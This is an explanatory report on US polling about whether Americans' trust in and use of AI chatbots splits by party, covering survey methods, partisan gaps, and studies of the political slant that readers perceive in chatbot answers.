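# Polls on whether Americans' trust in AI chatbots divides by party

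## What would it mean for chatbots to divide by party, and how can a poll show it?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and does small tasks in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 49% of American adults use one. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most common by a wide margin, used by 44% of adults. Google's Gemini comes next, then Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Elon Musk's Grok and Anthropic's Claude are each used by about one adult in ten or fewer.

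Some chatbot users ask about politics, and President Donald Trump has attacked what he calls "woke AI". Cable news audiences in the United States have long been split by party, and chatbot users may divide the same way. In such a split, called partisan sorting, Republicans and Democrats come to trust or use different things, so a person's party helps predict their choice. Pollsters look for it by measuring the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give a particular answer.

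### From party newspapers to partisan cable

Partisan news existed in America long before cable, as the political scientist Andrew Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, drawing on work by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin. Politicians funded many early newspapers, and as late as 1870 almost nine in ten urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party affiliation. In the twentieth century, printing became cheaper, journalism became a profession, and newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well as on ideology.

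Broadcasting had a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Part of the reasoning was that frequencies were scarce, so the market alone could not guarantee that Americans would hear every side. Critics said stations responded by avoiding controversy. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that new technology had given Americans an enormous choice of sources. Cable news, talk radio and later the internet weakened neutrality further.

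Hall leaves open which of these periods AI will resemble. Many models may compete on ideology, or a few large ones may try to look neutral. Some openly political chatbots already exist. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two of them and five mainstream chatbots with political quizzes, and found that the political newcomers performed unevenly. But the supply of partisan chatbots doesn't by itself show that users have divided by party, since people may ignore them. People may also choose a chatbot based on their opinion of the company's owner, regardless of the chatbot's answers, so only evidence about users can show whether they have sorted themselves.

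### What a sorted market looks like

Cable news is the benchmark for a party divide. In March 2025 Pew asked 9,482 adults about 30 news sources, and *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reported the results by party. The share of Democrats who trust Fox News comes from the same survey, as reported by the trade site NewscastStudio in *Pew: 56% of Republican-leaning consumers trust Fox* (2025).

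| | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly get news from Fox News | 57% | 18% | 39 points |
| Trust Fox News | 56% | 19% | 37 points |
| Regularly get news from CNN | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Trust CNN | 21% | 58% | 37 points |

More than nine in ten people in each party have heard of both channels, so differences in awareness do not explain these gaps. Indifference to the other side's channel does not fully explain them either, since 64% of Democrats distrust Fox News and 58% of Republicans distrust CNN.

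YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a newer poll, found a similar party divide. In May 2026, Democrats and Republicans were 85 points apart on both CNN and Fox News in net trust, the share who trust a source minus the share who distrust it. Pew's 37-point gap is not in net trust. Calculated that way, Pew's numbers for CNN are +44 among Democrats and −37 among Republicans, a difference of 81 points.

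Even news audiences don't divide completely by party. One Republican in five regularly gets news from CNN, and some outlets hardly divide the parties at all. For example, 10% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans get news from Forbes. Chatbots could therefore divide by party even if some of them had no partisan audience. A gap of 30 or 40 points between the parties on the leading chatbots would match cable news, while a gap of five points would be a slight lean.

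### Four things a poll can measure

Polls about AI and party ask about at least four different matters, and headlines often run them together.

Some poll questions measure how people feel about AI in general. Pew, for instance, asks whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years will be positive or negative. Other questions measure trust in the people in charge of AI, such as how much confidence respondents have in the government to regulate it effectively or in American companies to develop it responsibly. Pollsters also ask whether people use any chatbot. To measure which chatbots people choose, Pew lists several brands and asks which ones they ever use.

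Only people's choice of a particular chatbot is comparable to the cable figures. A poll on whether Americans watch television news or approve of television could completely miss the division between Fox News and CNN. Suppose that half of Republicans and half of Democrats use a chatbot, but all the Republican users use one brand and all the Democratic users use another. The parties would be completely sorted by brand even though there was no gap in chatbot use. If Democrats instead used chatbots twice as often as Republicans, but users in both parties divided among the brands in the same proportions, there would be a large gap in use and no sorting by brand.

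Among real groups, too, feelings about AI don't determine chatbot use. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots (66% do), yet Gottfried and colleagues found them the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society. Groups with similar overall use can also differ in which chatbots they use. Men and women are about equally likely to use some chatbot (50% and 47%) and equally likely to use ChatGPT, but 22% of men use Copilot, compared with 13% of women.

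Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is even less closely related to which chatbot a person chooses. That confidence depends partly on who is in government, so Democrats' and Republicans' answers are likely to change with the president. A Democrat who has no confidence in the current administration's AI policy may use the same chatbot as a Republican who has a lot.

Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in an answer. It may cause sorting, but it doesn't measure it, because people who see a slant may keep using the chatbot for other reasons, such as its usefulness with spreadsheets. Hall studied perceived slant in 2025 with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer.

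That possibility points to a weakness in the comparison with cable. People turn to a news channel for news, but only 13% of American adults told Pew that they get news from chatbots. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work, where an employer may well have picked the software. Estimates of political use depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites surveys in which the share of adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40%.

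A party difference in chatbot brand may also be a composition effect, a gap that arises because the parties' members differ in education, age, sex or job rather than because of their politics. In the Gallup survey of workers used in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), men made up 60% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. If Pew's Copilot figures for men and women held within each party, that difference would put Copilot use at about 18% among Republicans and 17% among Democrats. Sex alone would therefore explain a gap of about one point, but not a large one. Education and occupation may matter more. Bloom and Makridis found that the party gap in AI use at work disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

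Republicans and Democrats who use the same chatbot may get slightly different answers, which a poll question about brands can't detect. A television channel sends everyone the same programme, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations if its memory setting is on. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the slant of each answer, with the memory setting hidden from them. In a preliminary analysis, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift.

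### How pollsters find their respondents

The most reliable surveys on this subject use probability panels, such as Pew's American Trends Panel, which recruit members by random sampling. Since 2018, Pew has mailed letters to a random sample of addresses from the Postal Service's list, inviting the adult in each household whose birthday is next to join. Members take surveys regularly, nearly all of them online and a few by telephone.

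In February 2026, 5,119 of the 5,854 members whom Pew sampled completed the survey on AI, a response rate of 87%. But that rate counts only people who were already members. Only 12% of households had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of the people invited had then agreed to join, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew corrects for the losses by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party, 2024 vote and other characteristics. Weighting by party corrects the share of Republicans in the sample, but the Republicans who respond may still think differently from those who don't.

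The Gallup Panel is similar. Gallup says it has about 100,000 members, recruited at random by telephone or address, and that people can't volunteer to join. Bloom and Makridis's data on AI at work come from Gallup's workforce survey, in which many of the same people are interviewed repeatedly over time.

Opt-in samples consist of people who volunteered, usually online and often for small rewards. They are cheap, fast and sometimes very large. Their basic defect, as Gallup explains in an account of its own practice, is that nobody knows each person's chance of being included, so the usual margin-of-error formula does not strictly apply. Volunteers are also more inclined to say yes to questions and to rush through them, and bots are a growing problem. Opt-in polls can still be useful for studying party differences. If volunteers in both parties are equally prone to say yes too readily, the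 error inflates both percentages but distorts the gap between them less.

YouGov discloses that its polls are of this kind. Its media survey drew 2,102 adult citizens from an opt-in panel and weighted them by past vote, party and other traits. Hall, by contrast, calls the people who rated chatbot answers in his study a representative sample but does not say how they were recruited. Gallup considers that sort of description insufficient.

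Measuring a partisan gap within one survey is safer than comparing Republicans in one poll with Democrats in another, because surveys differ in method and wording. In the February 2026 poll behind YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce number of jobs in US* (2026), 63% of respondents had used AI. A few days later, Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots. The two polls had different samples and asked different questions.

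The smallest surveys here cover professionals. For *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) invited its members to answer online in March 2026, and 213 did. Surveys like this are useful because they report results for individual chatbots by party. Pew's 2026 report has a better sample and also covers individual chatbots, but its published tables don't split those results by party. However, political consultants don't represent voters well, because they work in partisan firms and use AI for their jobs far more than most people do.

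### Who counts as a Republican or a Democrat

Independents are the largest political group in the country, so how a pollster treats them can change what a partisan gap means. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that in 2025, 27% of adults called themselves Republicans, 27% Democrats and 45% independents. Gallup also asked the independents which way they leaned. Those who leaned Democratic made up 20% of all adults, those who leaned Republican 15%, and those who leaned neither way 10%.

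Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. On Gallup's figures, these leaners would make up about two in five "Democrats" and somewhat more than a third of "Republicans". YouGov's February poll on AI reports independents separately, so its party groups are smaller and probably more committed. The consultants' association also reports them separately, though only 11% of its respondents were independent or nonpartisan.

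Bloom and Makridis instead assign independents to the party they most recently named in an earlier survey, and drop anyone who has only ever answered "independent". This removes 19,333 of 60,062 responses, nearly a third. They also ran the figures with independents as a separate group. A five-point gap in their main results would therefore describe a rather different set of people from a five-point gap in Pew's.

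### When a gap is only noise

Any random sample misses the true figure by some amount, and a margin of error states how large the miss is likely to be. In Pew's February 2026 survey the margin is 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 points for Democrats, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The gap between the parties has a margin of its own, larger than either, because both estimates can be off. It is smaller than the two added together, because the errors are independent and will often partly cancel. The rule is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

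√(2.3² + 2.2²) = √10.13 ≈ 3.2 points

In that survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used a chatbot. The gap is 1 point with a margin of error of 3.2 points, so the true gap could easily be zero or slightly reversed. On the government's ability to regulate AI, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence. Allowing for sampling error, that 13-point gap is probably between about 10 and 16 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

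The 3.2-point margin assumes answers near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. If only a tenth of each party uses a chatbot, the margin on the gap between the parties falls to about 2 points, so a survey of Pew's size could detect a fairly modest partisan lean in its use. Claims that a gap has grown need more caution because they compare two gaps. With two surveys of this size, the margin on the change is about 4.5 points.

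Small surveys can detect only very large differences. The consultants' association reports a margin of error of 6.7 points for its whole sample of 213, but only about 96 people came from each party, so the margin is roughly 10 points for each party and 14 for the gap between them. In that survey, 77% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans used ChatGPT. That 10-point gap could be chance, though it would be a solid finding in Pew's larger panel.

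## Do Republicans and Democrats differ in how far they trust AI and how much they use it?

In 2026 Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost exactly the same rate, but Democrats are more worried about AI and have less confidence in the institutions in charge of it. A few years earlier, Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

### Concern about AI in general

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks down the answers by party. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 37% of all adults, which implies a Republican figure in the low or mid 40s. By 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Concern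 had risen by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap stayed at roughly 13 points.

After 2023, concern about AI fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. The two shifts mostly cancelled out, so the national share who were more concerned fell only from 52% to 50%. For the same reason, Pew's next national figure, 52% in June 2026, gives little idea of how opinion changed within each party after 2025 (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

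Other polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Fewer expected a negative effect on their own lives (33% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans), and the gap between the parties was smaller, only just larger than sampling error would explain.

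The gap was much wider in September 2026, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans may be partly due to YouGov leaving independents who lean toward a party out of its party groups. The figures also count only people who called the risks "very serious", and the parties may differ less on whether the risks are serious at all.

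Many Republicans as well as Democrats are uneasy about AI. In an autumn AP-NORC poll, 64% of all adults thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In Pew's February survey, 19% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about half the share who expected a negative one.

### Confidence in government and companies

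The parties have diverged most on whom they trust to manage AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the shares of Republicans and Democrats who have little or no confidence in two institutions.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
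| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the government. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans, a swing of 29 points. On companies, the parties went from no real gap to a 12-point one, a swing of 13 points. Even so, most people in both parties lack confidence in both the government and companies.

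The obvious explanation is that people trust whichever institutions their own party controls. ABC Audio (2026) suggested this when it reported the Pew figures, since a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. It also fits a wider pattern in which partisanship increasingly shapes Americans' confidence in government (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026).

The sizes of the two swings support the explanation, because the change of president should affect trust in the government more than trust in private companies. But it should affect trust in companies only if people associate them with the administration. Some people may, though Pew's question can't establish whether they do.

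Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 survey, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was almost exactly reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted. Neither party controls the EU, so control of government can't directly explain the gap in trust in the EU. A more likely reason is that Democrats are keener on international cooperation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 58% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies.

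The same Gallup survey found that Republicans and Democrats disagreed much less about whether to have rules for AI than about who should oversee it. In the survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

Party control probably accounts for much of the reversal on government, but it is a weaker explanation for the rest. It also doesn't fit the earlier 15-point rise in concern among Democrats, which happened while a Democrat was president. Pew has asked about government and companies only twice, and a great deal happened in AI between those polls, as well as an election. A better test will be whether the gap on government reverses again when the presidency next changes parties.

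### Gallup's surveys

The published results of Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University give a less complete breakdown by party than Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The article breaks down these results by age but not by party. It does the same for its question on jobs, where 79% of adults now expect AI to reduce the number available.

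It does give some party figures on trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Republicans trust businesses most, but the share of Republicans with at least some trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. The national figure was 27%. Republicans held the presidency throughout that year, so the drop does not fit well with the idea that trust simply rises when a person's party is in power.

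It is also hard to reconcile with a reputation survey that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People may like the technology more while growing warier of how businesses use it. They may also misjudge how their own opinions have changed, which is a reason to prefer surveys that repeat a question over time.

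The clearest party difference in the Bentley surveys is over advertising. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that 59% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 36% of Republicans view businesses' use of AI to make advertisements negatively. The 23-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is nearly as large as the one YouGov found on serious risks, but businesses' use of AI in advertising has little to do with asking a chatbot a question.

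Vigers and Lall's survey asked whether adults trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and found that 2% trusted it fully and 29% somewhat. Among people who use AI, 46% trusted it at least somewhat. The article gives no figures by party.

### Trust in AI for political information

A person can distrust AI companies and still believe what a chatbot tells them. Party gaps are smaller in polls about trust in AI's answers, especially on politics, than in polls about trust in institutions.

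The most direct evidence is a June 2026 poll of 2,585 voters, which the news service The Center Square reported in *Poll: Most Americans don’t trust AI for news*. Respondents said how far they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Overall, 57% trusted it "not very much" or "not at all". Among Republicans, 39% trusted it, compared with 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents who lean to neither party.

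The three figures most likely include people who trust AI "some", though the article describes them all as trusting it "a great deal". The figures average about 35%, and another 57% distrust AI, so the article's description would leave only about 8% for all the milder answers.

The gap between the parties is 5 points. The poll had 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats, so the margin of error on the gap would be about 4 points with perfect random sampling, and weighting would increase that margin. Republicans may trust AI's political information slightly more than Democrats do, or the parties may not differ. The gap between age groups was larger. 64% of people over 65 distrusted AI on this subject, compared with 54% of those under 30.

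In February, YouGov (2026) also found Republicans more trusting of AI in general, which 35% of all adults trusted at least a fair amount. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about a more demanding kind of trust, whether people would be comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. It found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable. The poll had 1,000 respondents, so the four-point difference between Republicans and Democrats could easily be chance.

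Some questions mix trust in a chatbot with trust in whoever runs it. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (October 2026) asked about a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about government services. A Democrat who distrusts such a chatbot may be judging the Trump administration rather than the software, so a party gap on this question would be weak evidence that the parties differ in how far they trust ChatGPT or Gemini.

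Few people in either party rely on chatbots for political information. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* found in May that 2% of adults named chatbots among their top three news sources, compared with 20% who named cable news. The share naming chatbots was very low in every major group.

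Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, Pew found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about them (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Such a low figure limits how far the parties could differ. If all of those users were Democrats, and Democrats were about half of adults, the partisan gap would be about 16 points, less than half the partisan gap in watching Fox News.

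### Chatbot use

In Pew's February 2026 survey (Gottfried et al.), 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they used chatbots. Use was about equal even though more Democrats had heard a lot about chatbots (49%, compared with 39% of Republicans).

Democrats are 12 points more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies, but they use those companies' products just as much.

### AI at work

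At work, though, Democrats use AI more. Bloom and Makridis studied 34,749 survey responses that Gallup collected in 2024 and 2025 from workers aged 25 to 65. They counted the people who said they used AI in their job daily or a few times a week.

| Weekly use of AI at work | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 13.2% | 9.6% | 3.6 points |
| Spring 2025 | 21.4% | 15.5% | 5.9 points |
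| Summer 2025 | 24.3% | 19.8% | 4.5 points |
| Late 2025 | 27.8% | 22.5% | 5.3 points |

Bloom and Makridis describe the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points between 2024 and 2025, although there is no clear trend within 2025. Relative to overall use, the gap has narrowed. Democrats were 38% more likely than Republicans to be weekly users in spring 2024 and 24% more likely in late 2025.

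The gap may be a composition effect. In this sample 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates use AI more, partly because more of them work at desks. Bloom and Makridis tested this with a regression, which estimates how much of a difference remains between Democrats and Republicans who are alike in other respects. Those other respects are called controls. In simplified form, the model is:

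weekly use = constant + β × Democrat + effects of the controls

"Democrat" is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican, so β is the party gap that remains after adjusting for the controls. Every version of the model controls for the survey date, because use was rising quickly.

| Controls, besides survey date | Democrats' lead in weekly use |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
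| Education | 0.8 points |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these | −2.1 points |

Education alone removes most of the gap, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check. In the education model, graduates are 16.2 points more likely to be weekly users than workers of the same party who never went to college. Workers with some college education, who make up 23% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, are 5.3 points more likely. The difference in education between the parties should therefore produce a gap of:

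(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 ≈ 4.0 points

Subtracting this from the raw gap of 4.8 points leaves 0.8, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

With all the controls, the gap reverses, and a Democrat is 2.1 points less likely to use AI weekly than a Republican with similar education and personal characteristics in the same broad occupation and industry. This reversal is less certain than the disappearance of the gap, because its margin of error is about 1.8 points and the true figure could be close to zero. The model also uses only 27,011 of the responses, since many lacked details such as occupation, and the remaining workers may not be typical.

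Whether to use the raw or the controlled figures depends on the question. The raw figures show that Democratic workers use AI more, so they will benefit more if it raises productivity or pay. The controlled figures are more relevant to whether politics leads Democrats and Republicans to make different choices about AI, and they show little sign that it does. They can't rule it out completely, because politics may influence whether people go to college or which jobs they take, and the controls would then remove some of its effect.

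The study has other limits as a guide to chatbots. Gallup defined AI for respondents as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, which covers far more than chatbots. The question was only about use at work, where the employer often decides whether to use AI. Democrats were about nine percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that their organisation had adopted AI tools.

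Leaving out lifelong independents hardly changes the gap between the parties. When Bloom and Makridis counted all independents as a separate group, weekly use in late 2025 was 27.6% among Democrats, 26.3% among independents and 22.2% among Republicans.

Pew's finding of equal use and Gallup's finding of a gap at work can both be true, because Pew's figure covers all adults, including retired people, and counts use at home. The gap at work also appears when occasional users are counted. 45% of Democratic workers and 35% of Republican workers used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, so Gallup's question about frequent use doesn't fully explain the difference between the polls. The more likely explanation is that Democrats' jobs give them more occasion to use AI, and that Republicans use chatbots at home as much as Democrats do, or slightly more.

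## Do Republicans and Democrats see political slant in chatbots' answers?

Republicans and Democrats use chatbots equally often, and in the largest study of political slant in the answers, they mostly agreed. Americans read answers without knowing which company's model wrote them, and both parties saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats.

The study is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College, and Grimmer and Hall, both at Stanford University. Its results describe particular large language models, the programs that write chatbots' answers. Companies offer several models and replace them often, so ChatGPT or Gemini may behave differently a year later.

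### How the study turned judgements into a score

Researchers had often given models political quizzes. Hall thought quizzes were too unlike the way people really use chatbots (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The team instead put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected answers in ordinary prose. Two of the questions ask whether to impose more tariffs and whether to raise the federal minimum wage significantly (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Facts alone can't settle most of the topics because they depend on values.

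Next, 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, with the models' names removed. As Grimmer describes the task in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias. They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model. In the simplest version of such a score, a judgement of "left" counts as −1, "no slant" as 0 and "right" as +1. Suppose 100 people judge an answer about the death penalty, and 40 call it left-leaning, 23 right-leaning and 37 unslanted. The score is:

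(23 − 40) / 100 = −0.17

A score near zero can mean that most readers saw no slant, or that equal numbers saw opposite slants. Grimmer says the team also calculated the share of readers who saw any slant, which helps distinguish between the two.

Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life always has value. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that readers scored an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

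### What readers in each party saw

Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven, according to Harrison. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

| Model | Average slant | Topics seen as left-leaning | Topics seen as unslanted | Topics seen as right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
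| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

In the current version of their paper, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also highlight one widely used model that readers saw as left-leaning on 24 topics. These counts measure how consistent a lean is, but they are a poor guide to its size. If the scores work as in the example above, o3's −0.17 means that "left" judgements outnumbered "right" ones by only 17 in every 100.

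When the researchers pooled each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, had the second strongest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek did not differ measurably from neutral.

Hall and his colleagues repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. This time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. The first ranking pooled several models from each company, while the later one compared individual models, so the new ranking doesn't prove that Grok had moved left.

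In 2025 a Republican who disliked the slant of ChatGPT's answers could have found more neutral ones from Gemini, but no major chatbot clearly leaned right. In cable news, by contrast, each party has a leading channel that the other distrusts.

Seeing more slant also doesn't seem to have made Republicans trust AI less on politics. In The Center Square's June 2026 poll, they trusted political information from AI at least as much as Democrats did. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, Westwood says that neither party trusts AI to be neutral.

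### Do people want answers from their own side?

The researchers also tried to reduce the perceived slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often, and readers saw less slant in them. The drop in perceived slant was greatest among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

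This alone doesn't show that Republicans want neutrality. They had seen the original answers as left-leaning, so a neutral answer was also closer to their own side. They might have liked a right-leaning answer even better.

Readers' ratings of quality help separate the two explanations. Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than the other two groups did. But Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that all three groups rated unslanted answers much higher than answers slanted either way.

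On average, neither Republicans nor Democrats preferred answers from their own side to balanced ones. This is good evidence against mass demand for partisan chatbots, but an average can hide a minority who want one, and that minority may be large enough to support such a product.

The ratings may also be circular. When the same person judges an answer's slant and its quality, they may call it "unslanted" partly because they agree with it. The ratings also had no consequences for respondents, and people may praise balance in a survey but still enjoy hearing that they are right.

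At a March 2025 conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution, several experts predicted that users would choose among a range of models with different political values. Hall sees some merit in this, because no company would then be dictating values to everyone. He also worries that people would choose a chatbot that tells them only what they already believe.

### What blind ratings leave out

Hall acknowledges that readers may see a true answer as biased or a false one as neutral, so perceived slant is not a measure of accuracy. This would be a serious flaw in a study of which chatbot is most truthful. It matters less for partisan sorting, because users who leave a chatbot over its politics will be acting on the slant they perceive.

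A bigger limitation for sorting is that respondents didn't know which company had produced each answer. Hiding the names is the only way to get a judgement of the text alone, but it means the study can't measure trust in a brand. A Republican might distrust an answer on learning that it came from OpenAI, or think better of one from Grok because of Musk, even though readers who didn't know the source rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning.

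A chatbot's reputation can affect how people judge it. *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which researchers warned some participants that the chatbot was biased. Both Republicans and Democrats who got the warning saw more bias against their own side. The warning also lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect, and willingness to use AI to challenge one's own beliefs by 0.20.

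So far, though, many Americans may not know the brands well enough for this to matter. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded adults' spoken answers to open questions in May, and most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. The brands' reputations could become more partisan as people learn who owns them.

Rating an answer also differs from choosing a product, since people may keep using a chatbot whose slant they dislike. In Verasight's March 2026 survey, 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Most people therefore have little direct experience of the slant the study measured and little reason to switch chatbots because of it.

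### Have newer models become more neutral?

Companies have since replaced the models that respondents rated in 2025. The Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer ones in June 2026, and a reporter classified each answer by whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

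| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini was again the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its answers still leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

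However, the Post had limited the models' answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect normal use. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested the objection by removing the restrictions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
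|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Also no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Questions counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats held the supposed left-wing view or fewer than 30% of Republicans held the supposed right-wing one. One was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Dropping them makes sense, because a model that opposes conquest isn't siding with Democrats against most Republicans.

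Under a stricter scoring that looked for any preference between the two sides, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still favoured the left at least a little. AI models did this scoring, with some checks by hand, so it doesn't measure what Republican and Democratic readers would see.

The critique is also relevant to the 2025 study. According to Schaul, Westwood and his colleagues used the same instructions as the Post, except that they allowed longer answers. Those instructions called the answer an "essay", which may encourage a model to argue for one side. Some of the slant readers saw may therefore come from instructions that ordinary users never give. The comparison between parties is more reliable, because Republicans and Democrats judged answers produced in the same way.

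Grok may have changed the most since then. Brookings found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) described a test in which the research studio Convovo required two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

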